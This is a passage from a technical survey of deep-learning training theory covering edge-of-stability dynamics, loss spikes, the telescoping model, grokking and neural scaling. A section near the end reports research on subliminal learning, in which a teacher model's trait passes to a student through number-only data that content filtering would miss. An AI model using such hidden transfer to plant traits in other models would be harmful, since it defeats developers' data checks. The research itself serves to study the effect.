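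The learning rate thus sets the speed of training and, separately, limits which regions the weights can enter. The loss never rises along the central flow. The recorded training loss is higher than the loss along the flow by $\sigma^2/\eta$ on average, because the real weights bounce between the walls of a valley while the central flow runs along its floor.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested central flows for gradient descent and two versions of RMSProp, which is equivalent to Adam without momentum. One version divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, and the simpler one uses the same divisor for all weights. They trained a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10, and three sequence models (an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba network) on a sorting task.

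The weights generally stayed close to the central flow, while gradient flow drifted away from them. The central flow also matched the smoothed loss curve and the network's outputs. In one stretch of training, a vision transformer had three directions at the threshold, and the theory correctly predicted the variance of the oscillation along each. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) found approximate agreement for a fully connected network and two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20. It also found that switching from the central flow to gradient flow left the kernel less aligned with the target, so the oscillations affect what the network learns as well as how fast.

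According to the theory for the simpler version of RMSProp, the actual step size settles at $2/S$ at the edge of stability, whatever learning rate the engineer chose. A higher learning rate only strengthens the penalty on sharpness. This can slow training at first, but it steers the weights towards flatter regions, where the steps can be larger. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the penalty from the flow, training was slower in the long run.

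The central flow approximates training less accurately at large learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with activation functions that change slope abruptly, such as ReLU. It is usually more accurate for squared error than for cross-entropy, for reasons that are not fully understood. At very large learning rates, real training sometimes diverges midway, but the central flow never does. Computing the flow also takes so much computation that it could be tested only on small networks with full-batch training.

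*Rod Flow* (2026) proposes an alternative to the central flow that keeps the size of the oscillation as a variable. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) derives both flows from a common starting point. Rod flow averages only over the alternation from one step to the next, so it retains the rise and fall in the table above, whereas the central flow averages over whole cycles. Both flows tracked a small network trained with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), so the approach extends to momentum. Rod flow is the more promising of the two for studying individual spikes.

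### Why the sharpness rises

None of this explains progressive sharpening, but a deep linear network gives a partial explanation. For one mode of strength $s$ in a two-layer network with equal layers, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(s-a)^2$, where $a$ is the product of the two weights. Its sharpness is the larger of $s-a$ and $3a-s$. As $a$ grows from near zero to $s$, the sharpness falls from $s$ to $s/2$ and then climbs to $2s$. Real networks often show a similar early dip. With $L$ equal layers, the final sharpness is $L\,s^{2-2/L}$, so a mode of strength 4 ends at a sharpness of 8 in a two-layer network and about 19 in a three-layer one. This increase is far too small to account for the 350-fold increase in the VGG network.

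*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that more training data, more layers and bigger batches each make the sharpness rise more in practice. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that the sharpness rises at every step until it crosses $2/\eta$, but only in a toy classifier with carefully chosen initial weights. No general theory yet predicts how sharp a given network will become.

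### Small batches and adaptive optimisers

With small random batches, the sharpness of the full loss usually levels off below $2/\eta$, and the smaller the batch, the lower the level. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that does settle at the threshold. They call it batch sharpness:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_B\big[\nabla L_B^{\top} H_B\,\nabla L_B\big]}{\mathbb{E}_B\big[\|\nabla L_B\|^2\big]}$$

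Here $L_B$ is the loss on a batch $B$ and $H_B$ is its Hessian. The ratio measures the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient. It stayed near $2/\eta$ across batch sizes and learning rates in a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a residual network.

Small batches make the weights jitter even on a gentle slope, so oscillation alone does not prove that training is at the edge of stability. Andreyev and Beneventano tested whether training was at the edge by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch partway through. If batch sharpness had already reached $2/\eta$, the loss spiked and the weights moved to a flatter region. Otherwise, only the jitter increased. A run of unusually sharp batches can cause the same kind of spike without any change in settings.

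Their experiments covered only image classification and plain stochastic gradient descent. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports a similar edge with momentum, at a level that depends on the batch size. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), with batches of 100 and a threshold of 200, batch sharpness reached about 183, while the sharpness of the full loss was about 200. Andreyev and Beneventano usually found that batch sharpness was the higher of the two.

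Adaptive optimisers need another definition, because they rescale the gradient before each step. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give the threshold for AdamW as

$$\left(\frac{2}{\eta}-\gamma\right)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight decay and $\beta_1$ sets the momentum. With the common choice $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the last factor is 19. In GPT-style transformers, the rescaled sharpness stayed at this threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the rate fell.

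The Hessian's top eigenvalue takes too much compute to calculate for large models, so Kalra and colleagues find the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss, which takes five or six evaluations, and divide 2 by it. In saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, this measure dropped early and then rose through 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. This shows progressive sharpening at a realistic scale, but not that the model was at the edge of stability, because the learning rate was falling and so the threshold was rising too.

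The rising threshold helps explain the jump in SmolLM3's sharpness that Rofin and colleagues linked to forgetting. A lower learning rate removes the cap that had kept the sharpness down.

Kalra and colleagues also used their measure to choose data for further training on mathematics. They calculated how large a step on each mixture could be before it raised the loss on pretraining text or other tasks. A mixture with about 70% pretraining text allowed the largest step. When they trained the model on a billion tokens, a mixture with about 60% pretraining text gave the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge.

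The rule is harder to apply to the Muon optimiser. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz et al., 2026) found that Muon remained stable above the threshold that limits Adam and RMSProp. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw et al., 2026) measured sharpness using a notion of distance suited to each optimiser. Measured this way, sharpness rose to around or above $2/\eta$ for several methods, including spectral descent, a close relative of Muon. The exact limit for Muon itself is still unknown.

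### Flat solutions and test error

It is doubtful that flat solutions generalise better, so the edge of stability may not help explain generalisation even if large learning rates keep the sharpness low. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a two-weight loss, $\frac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$, which shows why. Every point with $w_1w_2 = 1$ is a minimum, with curvature $w_1^2+w_2^2$. If the network's output is $w_1w_2x$, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(2,0.5)$ compute the same function and have the same test error, but their curvatures are 2 and 4.25.

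The evidence is mixed on whether flatter solutions generalise better. Damian and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent generalised better at large learning rates in a standard setting. Čović and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, sharper solutions had a larger gap between training and test performance, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.69 within each optimiser, so sharpness accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in that gap. Kalra and colleagues cite work in which flatter solutions did worse in some settings. Sharpness also measures curvature only in the most curved direction, whereas Bayesian theories measure flatness by the volume of weights with low loss.

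### Loss spikes in large runs

A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss that interrupts a smooth decline. Google's engineers dealt with spikes in training PaLM, a large language model, by going back to an earlier saved version and skipping some of the data. The cycle that Damian and colleagues describe produces spikes of roughly this shape, and Adam is another reason to expect them.

Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which it tracks with a running average. As the gradients shrink during training, the steps grow relative to them, which pushes the rescaled sharpness towards its threshold. If the weights then start to oscillate, the gradients grow, but the running average lags behind. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$ the average covers roughly the last thousand steps, and with 0.95 about the last twenty. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) links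 loss spikes to this threshold. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) works out how the mismatch between Adam's two memory lengths governs large spikes, but only for losses with a single weight.

Records from large runs fit this account only loosely. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on training a language model, found that the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training, and attributed many such spikes to aggressive learning rates and lag in Adam's averages. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reported that a 32-billion-parameter model of similar design had only 52% of its spikes in that period, not far above the 40% expected from an even spread. An explanation based only on high early learning rates would not predict so many late spikes.

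The stability models treat the loss as a black box, so they leave out the effects of the data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that a few tokens with losses above 100 accounted for most of the height of certain fast spikes. Guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens would give a loss of 11.5, so the model was confidently wrong about those few tokens. Ignoring 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes but made training less effective overall. Other proposed causes of spikes include growing attention and output scores.

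*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) added noise to the training text. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random seed, two diverged, one recovered from a loss spike and one was stable. With clean text and the same settings, none of 20 runs with different seeds diverged. A useful theory would therefore have to predict the probability of divergence from the data as well as the learning rate. The central flow cannot do this because it never diverges.

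None of these models has forecast when a spike will occur in a large run. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, published in November 2026, still lists as an open question whether such spikes are crossings of the stability threshold. Statistical warnings may be useful sooner than these models. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) tested simple measures on the training logs of transformers with slingshot spikes, a recurring kind seen with adaptive optimisers. Several measures computed from the loss alone, including its roughness, gave warning of all 23 spikes. The gradient norm, which engineers commonly monitor, gave little warning in the K2-Horizon runs.

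## Training as a sum of small linear updates

The telescoping model approximates a trained neural network as a sum of small linear updates, one for each step of training. The NTK model linearises the network only once, around its initial weights, and loses accuracy when the features change. The telescoping model linearises it again at every step, so the features can change, but computing the sum requires training the network first. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) used the model to study double descent, grokking, the averaging of trained networks and the weakness of networks on some tabular data. Similar first-order reasoning explains a failure called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from apparently unrelated data.

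### Linearising at every step

Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after step $t$. The final output of any network is its initial output plus all the changes along the way:

$$f(x;\theta_T) = f(x;\theta_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(x;\theta_t)-f(x;\theta_{t-1})\big]$$

The model replaces each change with its first-order approximation, $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_{t-1})\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, substituting the weight update gives

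$$\tilde f_T(x) = f(x;\theta_0) - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i} K_t(x,x_i)\,g_{it}$$

Here $g_{it}$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction on example $i$. $K_t$ is the NTK at the weights just before step $t$, divided by the batch size and set to zero for examples outside the batch.

The one-weight function $f = \theta^2$ shows why this helps. If training moves $\theta$ from 1 to 2, the output rises from 1 to 4. A single linearisation at the start gives 3. Linearising at each of ten equal steps gives 3.9, and a hundred steps give 3.99. The total error is proportional to the step size, so the model is accurate only when the learning rate is small.

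Jeffares and colleagues tested the approximation on a three-layer ReLU network of width 200, trained on 1,000 MNIST images to tell 3s from 5s. The telescoping model's error was orders of magnitude smaller than a single linearisation's. Its test accuracy was visibly the same as the network's, while the single linearisation's differed substantially late in training. Adam takes larger steps than plain gradient descent, so it needed a lower learning rate for the approximation to be as precise. The model does not work well for training at the edge of stability, where second-order effects influence how the weights change.

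The equation also shows the effects of common design choices. Adam changes how much each weight's gradient counts in the kernel. Momentum reuses errors from earlier steps, which can partly offset weight decay. A sigmoid, whose output $p$ lies between 0 and 1, multiplies an example's kernel weight by $p(1-p)$, so an example with output 0.5 has about 25 times the kernel weight of one with output 0.99, even if the confident answer is wrong.

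### Effective parameters

With the squared loss, $g_{it}$ is the prediction minus the label, so every update is a weighted sum of labels and earlier predictions. Working back to the start of training gives

$$\tilde f_T(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x)\,y_i + c(x)$$

where $s_i(x)$ is the weight that the prediction at $x$ puts on label $y_i$, and $c(x)$ comes from the initial function. Jeffares and colleagues use these weights to measure the complexity of what the network has learned. On a set of $m$ inputs, the number of effective parameters is

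$$p = \frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_j)^2$$

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. A model that always predicts the average label has 1 effective parameter, a model that averages the ten nearest labels has 100, and a model that copies the nearest label has 1,000.

This measure is closely related to test error. If the labels carry independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the weights $s_i$ do not depend on that noise, then the noise adds $\sigma^2p/n$ to the average squared error. In a real network the kernels change in response to the labels, so the relation is only approximate.

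The number of effective parameters can differ between training and test inputs, unlike a count of weights. Jeffares and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 5,000 hidden units to tell cats from dogs in 1,000 small grey CIFAR-10 images. Test error showed double descent as width increased. The number of effective parameters kept rising with width on the training images, but fell on the test images past the interpolation threshold. By this measure, very wide networks were computing simpler functions on new images, so the second descent no longer conflicts with the classical U-shaped curve.

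On MNIST, test error peaked only when 20% of the training images had noisy labels, in line with the kernel formula for double descent. That formula gives the height of the peak from eigenvalues known before training. The effective parameters require a finished training run but no test labels, so they can reveal harmless overfitting even when the new data is unlabelled. Calculating them takes a lot of computation because it uses the gradient of every training and test example at every step. One random seed of the double-descent experiments took about 36 hours on average.

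### Explanations of grokking

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark proposed in 2022 that grokking depends on the size of the weights. A network with large initial weights first fits the training data without generalising, then generalises only after weight decay has shrunk the weights. Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that weight decay favours a part of the network that generalises over one that memorises.

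This account gives a rough timescale, since weight decay of strength $\lambda$ on its own halves the weights in about $0.69/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Jeffares and colleagues repeated the MNIST version of the experiment with $\eta = 0.0001$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and initial weights six times the usual size. Halving the weights would then take about 69,000 steps, and the network took on the order of 100,000 steps to generalise.

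But grokking also occurs without weight decay. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports it in a two-layer network learning modular arithmetic, while the norm of the network's weights was growing. The paper proposes that the network first fits the training data in the lazy regime, using its initial features, and learns better features only later.

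Their main example has a quadratic target that depends on one direction $\beta$ in a $D$-dimensional input:

$$y = \tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2, \qquad f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(w_i\cdot x), \qquad \phi(h) = h+\frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2$$

The initial kernel strongly favours linear functions, and a small $\epsilon$ makes it worse at quadratic ones. Kernel regression needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to learn the target, while a network that turns its weights towards $\beta$ needs only on the order of $D$. The experiment used $D = 100$ and 550 examples, which is far too few for the initial kernel but enough for a network that learns features.

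According to Kumar and colleagues, grokking needs three conditions. The initial kernel must fit the task poorly, the dataset must be large enough for the network to generalise eventually but not immediately, and training must start in the lazy regime. The multiplier $\alpha$ controls how lazy training is without changing the initial weights. Raising it lengthened the delay before generalisation, and lowering it removed grokking altogether, including in a one-layer transformer. Large initial weights also make a network lazy, which would explain why earlier researchers had linked grokking to the weight norm. *Position* (2025) lists other ways to leave the lazy regime and remove the delay, such as scaling up the targets or scaling down the inputs.

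Jeffares and colleagues repeated the polynomial experiment, in which the weights grow, and the MNIST experiment, in which weight decay shrinks them. In both, the late fall in test error coincided with a growing gap between the numbers of effective parameters on training and test inputs. When generalisation came later, so did the gap. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, test error rose at first, and the network briefly had more effective parameters on test inputs than on training inputs.

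The large initial weights in the MNIST experiment also produced very large initial outputs, although the labels were only 0 and 1. Training had to remove these outputs before the network could generalise. With ordinary initial weights, it generalised in about 100 steps instead of 100,000.

The accounts lead to different expectations:

| Observation | Weight-norm account | Lazy-to-rich account | Effective parameters |
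|---|---|---|---|
| Training without weight decay | No grokking | Grokking still possible | No forecast |
| Larger output multiplier, same initial weights | No longer delay | Longer delay | No forecast |
| Late fall in test error | Weights shrink | Features change | Training and test values diverge |

The evidence in the first two rows favours the lazy-to-rich account, but it doesn't cover every case either. Jeffares and colleagues cite work showing that simple linear estimators, which have no features to change, can grok. Effective parameters could describe this case too, because they don't specify a cause.

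Weight decay may still matter where the lazy-to-rich account holds. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly among weights that also fit the training data until it reaches the feature-learning solution. Weight decay can trigger or speed up the drift in this account. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between the weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

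### Boosted trees and irregular data

Gradient-boosted trees are a standard method for tabular data, such as records of house sales. The method adds up many small decision trees, each of which it fits to the errors that remain. A tree sorts inputs into groups called leaves and predicts the average of the training values in each leaf. The full prediction is

$$\hat f(x) = h_0(x) - \gamma\sum_{t}\sum_i K^{\text{tree}}_t(x,x_i)\,g_{it}$$

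This is the telescoping equation with a tree kernel in place of the tangent kernel. If $x$ and $x_i$ share a leaf, the tree kernel is one divided by the number of training examples in that leaf, and otherwise it is zero. For any input, the kernel values therefore lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over the training examples. The tangent kernel of a neural network has no such bound. For the model $f = wx$, it is $xx_i$, so an input ten times larger gets an update ten times larger.

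Jeffares and colleagues inferred that networks should lose more accuracy than trees on unusual inputs, and tested this on four datasets with more than 20,000 examples each. They removed the most unusual inputs before training and mixed them into the test sets in increasing proportions. The trees were already more accurate on ordinary inputs, and their advantage grew with the share of unusual inputs. The largest values of the network's kernel also grew. On California housing data, however, those values stayed below their training maximum, so exceeding the range seen in training can't fully explain the trees' growing advantage.

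The hypothesis drawn from the model here was falsifiable. The evidence for it is still correlational, because nobody limited the network's kernel to see whether the gap would close. The test also withheld unusual inputs from training, so it measures extrapolation more than the ability to learn from irregular data.

### Averaging the weights of two networks

If two copies of a network share the early part of a training run and then train separately, engineers can often average their weights without losing accuracy. This is surprising because a network's output is not linear in its weights. For example, if $f = pqx$, the weights $(p,q) = (1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give $f = x$, but their average, $(0,0)$, gives $f = 0$.

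A linear approximation gives a possible reason. Let the copies split at weights $\theta^*$ and then move by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. If the gradients of the output no longer change after the split,

$$f\big(x;\theta^*+\tfrac12(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)\big) \approx \tfrac12 f(x;\theta^*+\Delta_1)+\tfrac12 f(x;\theta^*+\Delta_2)$$

Averaging the weights then gives almost the same result as averaging the outputs, which usually performs at least as well as the individual networks.

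To test this, Jeffares and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10. At twelve points during training, they copied the network and trained the copies on the same data in different orders. Averaging the copies' weights stopped reducing accuracy when the copies were made after about the time the gradients became more stable. The gradients stabilized most clearly in the output layer. Those in other layers kept changing, so the networks were not training linearly even when averaging worked.

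Pretraining on house-number images made averaging work better and made the gradients in the hidden and output layers more stable. But the gradients of the batch-normalisation parameters, which rescale signals inside the network, changed more than before. Jeffares and colleagues conclude that gradient stability cannot fully explain why averaging works. Stable gradients are sufficient for averaging to work, but these networks did not fully meet that condition.

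### Measurement and prediction

The telescoping model is accurate for almost any smooth network if the steps are small enough, so its accuracy does not favour one explanation of generalisation over another. It also takes the weights at every step as input, so engineers can't use it to find out before training whether a network will grok or how wide it should be. It is useful for measurement and occasionally, as with the trees, for suggesting hypotheses. A predictive theory would have to describe how the kernels $K_t$ change, given the data and the design of the network.

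### Signal, noise and a changing kernel

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, try to derive general laws without assuming how, or how much, the kernel changes. They do assume that the network's output is twice differentiable in the weights, which strictly speaking rules out ReLU networks, and that the loss is convex in the outputs. Their central results describe gradient flow.

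For the squared loss, let $r(0)$ be the vector of errors on the $n$ training examples before training, and let $P$ be the matrix that turns it into the final errors, $r(T) = P\,r(0)$. Litman and Guo measure how much error training removes in each direction with

$$W = \frac{n}{2}\big(I-P^{\top}P\big)$$

A direction here is a pattern of errors across the training examples. The reservoir is the set of directions in which $W$ is zero, and the signal channel is the set of directions in which training removes error.

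Errors in the reservoir provably cannot affect any test prediction. A pattern $h$ of training errors belongs to the reservoir only if $\sum_i h_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$ stays zero throughout training, so it never moves the weights. Suppose the same photograph appears twice, with the labels 0 and 1. The network can fit only the average, and the disagreement between the labels remains as training error without affecting any other prediction.

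Litman and Guo use this division to interpret grokking as signal that moves out of the reservoir when the kernel changes, which resembles Kumar and colleagues' explanation. They interpret double descent as noise that moves between the reservoir and the signal channel as the network grows. They interpret benign overfitting, in which a network fits noisy labels but still generalises, as noise held in the reservoir.

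The exact theorem does not support this last interpretation. If a network fits every label, then $P\,r(0) = 0$. For any $h$ in the reservoir, $P^{\top}Ph = h$, and therefore

$$h\cdot r(0) = (Ph)\cdot(P\,r(0)) = 0$$

The initial error then has no component in the reservoir. The theorem explains why noise the network has not fitted is harmless, but fitted noise is harmless only if it has little effect at the test inputs, and the reservoir cannot guarantee that.

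A separate argument covers noise in the signal channel. The consistent part of the gradient adds up in proportion to training time $T$, while random differences between batches of size $b$ add up only as $\sqrt{\eta T/b}$. Training four times as long therefore quadruples the consistent part but only doubles the random part. Fitted label noise can also contribute to the consistent part, and Litman and Guo bound this contribution by assuming that replacing two training examples barely changes the gradients. This assumption comes close to assuming that the network does not memorise individual examples.

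They also prove that, under squared loss, a single matrix converts the change in training outputs into the change in test outputs, however much the kernel changes. In an experiment where the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, the test changes computed with this matrix had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual ones and a relative error of 16.5%. The matrix comes from the same training run, so this result also reconstructs the test changes rather than predicting them.

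The theory has produced a practical tool. Litman and Guo modify Adam so that it updates a weight only if

$$\mu^2 > \frac{\sigma^2}{b-1}$$

where $\mu$ is the average gradient for that weight over a batch and $\sigma^2$ is its variance between examples. With 101 examples in a batch, the average must be more than a tenth of the standard deviation. On division modulo 97, with a quarter of the table for training, a transformer reached 95% test accuracy after 5,950 steps instead of 29,450. They also fine-tuned a small language model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between answers, after reversing 30% of the preferences. Its accuracy rose from 56.6% with the standard optimiser to 64.1%, and it stayed about three times closer to the original model. These results support filtering out inconsistent gradients, but they do not test the theory's account of double descent or benign overfitting.

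Litman posted an essay about the work, *A Theory of Deep Learning*, to Hacker News, where it drew a few comments. One commenter thought it only redescribed what networks do, and another wanted a theory that could predict scaling laws. A third worried that the reservoir might be defined as whatever does not affect test predictions, which would make the theory circular. The definition in fact uses only training errors, and the lack of effect on test predictions is a theorem. The same commenter also asked why training should put signal and noise in the right places, which the theorem does not explain.

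### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through unrelated data. In one example, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. A developer who checks the training data for unwanted content will find nothing to remove, because it contains only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B.

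Their theorem concerns a teacher and a student that start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on its own loss $L$, so its weights move by $\Delta_T = -\eta_T\nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student then takes a small step to match the teacher's outputs on some inputs $u$. If $J_u$ is the matrix of gradients of those outputs at $\theta_0$, the outputs of the two models differ by about $J_u\Delta_T$. With squared error, the student's step is

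$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\sum_u J_u^{\top}J_u\,\Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \approx \eta\sum_u\|J_u\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points against the teacher's. It changes the teacher's loss $L$ by about $\nabla L\cdot\Delta_S = -\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T/\eta_T$, which is never positive. This holds for any inputs, including ones unrelated to $L$. If the teacher's step changed its outputs on those inputs at all, the student also improves at the teacher's task.

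A network with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the trait grows with the first weight, and the output for numbers grows equally with both. The teacher raises the first weight by 1, which also raises its number output by 1. A student with the same gradients matches this output by raising both weights by 0.5, so it gets half the teacher's increase in the trait. Another student starts from different weights, where its number output falls with the first weight and rises with the second. It matches the teacher by lowering the first weight by 0.5 and raising the second by 0.5, which weakens the trait.

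The clearest tests use MNIST. The teacher and student networks each have ten outputs for the digits and some auxiliary outputs that are not used to train the teacher. The student learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. In the experiments in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the student then classified real digits substantially better than chance, but only if it started from the same initial weights as the teacher.

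Li and colleagues explain this with a kernel that links the auxiliary outputs to the digit outputs through the layers they share. After one teacher step and one student step on single examples, the digit outputs $z$ change by

$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\,MM^{\top}\nabla_z\ell$$

where $\ell$ is the teacher's loss and $M$ describes how training on the auxiliary outputs changes the digit outputs. Since $MM^{\top}$ cannot reverse a direction, the change cannot point away from the correct answer. The rank of $M$ is at most the number of auxiliary outputs, so having too few of them limits what the student can learn. Noise images work better than real ones, according to Li and colleagues, because they activate the shared layers more broadly.

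The guarantee covers only one step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tracked the gradients throughout training. On 78% of steps, the gradient for matching the teacher pointed in a direction that also helped with classifying digits. The average cosine between this gradient and the one for classifying digits was only 0.0075, so they were almost perpendicular. The student still reached an average accuracy of 55%, with individual runs between 26% and 76%.

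Language models fit the theorem less closely. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA matrices, which sets how many independent directions fine-tuning can use. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Before fine-tuning, one student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterward, it did so in 50.4% when the system prompt was the same as in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty.

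*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer when fine-tuning all the weights of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, or when using plain gradient descent instead of Adam. These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives the sign of the effect but not its size, and so is little help in predicting when the effect will be large enough to notice.

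In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo did observe transfer with plain gradient descent on all the weights of Pythia-160M. They also questioned the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must share their initial weights so that the student can trace the patterns in the data back to the same trait. They compared versions of Pythia that differed in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted a run as successful if the student was more likely than every control student to choose the teacher's animal.

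| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights, though they helped a great deal in Pythia models. They mattered less in OLMo models, where the median gain was 2.1 points when teacher and student shared initial weights but not pretraining text, and 3.4 points when they shared the text but not the weights. These results do not contradict the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for transfer, but transfer between models with different initial weights needs another explanation.

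Tang and colleagues found one possible route for the transfer in how often the teacher chose each number. They drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies, which destroyed every pattern within the lists. These new lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo, so most of the signal in OLMo must depend on the order or context of the numbers.

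## Learning as the acquisition of discrete skills

The quantization model treats a network's knowledge as a collection of separate skills, each of which the network either has or lacks. Larger networks and networks with more training data have more skills, and every network learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the frequencies with which skills are useful follow a power law, the average loss does too, even though each skill is learned suddenly. A single number, the exponent of the frequencies, determines how loss falls with model size, data and training time, whereas the telescoping model requires a record of the whole training run.

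### From skill frequencies to scaling exponents

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, call the skills quanta, after the smallest units of energy in physics. One quantum might be a fact and another a procedure, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They assume that the share of predictions that rely on the $k$th most useful skill is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

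where $\alpha$ is positive and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all ranks, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction relies on one skill, and that its loss is $b$ without the skill and $a$ with it. A network with the first $n$ skills then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

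If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the number of parameters $N$, and the loss above its floor falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. This is the same form as in the random-feature model, with skills in place of modes.

The exponent for data is smaller, because rare skills seldom come up in the training set. If a network needs $\tau$ examples of a skill to learn it, the last skill it can learn from $D$ examples satisfies $Dp_n = \tau$. That gives $n \propto D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and so

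$$L - a \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

The loss falls with the same exponent in the number of training steps if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the most common skill matters for 38% of predictions, the tenth for 1.2% and the thousandth for about one in 83,000. The table assumes that each skill takes 1,000 parameters and 100 examples. The last column is the share of predictions that rely on a skill the network lacks. This share is proportional to the loss above the floor.

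| Skills learned | Parameters needed | Examples needed | Predictions without the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 24% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 260,000 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 8.3 million | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 260 million | 0.8% |

Halving the loss takes four times as many parameters or eight times as much data.

The model therefore predicts that the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent, but only some measurements fit this. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. For DeepMind's language models, the original fit gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, fairly close to the predicted 0.25. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a later fit to the same models that raised the data exponent to 0.37. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from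 many earlier studies and found them too messy to settle the question.

### Five hundred parity tasks

To test whether the mechanism works in a real network, Michaud and colleagues designed a problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position selects one of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions among the last 100 bits is odd or even, and it must learn those positions from examples. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

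They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units. On each subtask the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. These hundreds of drops came at different times, roughly in order of subtask frequency, so the average loss over all subtasks declined smoothly and followed approximate power laws in parameters, steps and data.

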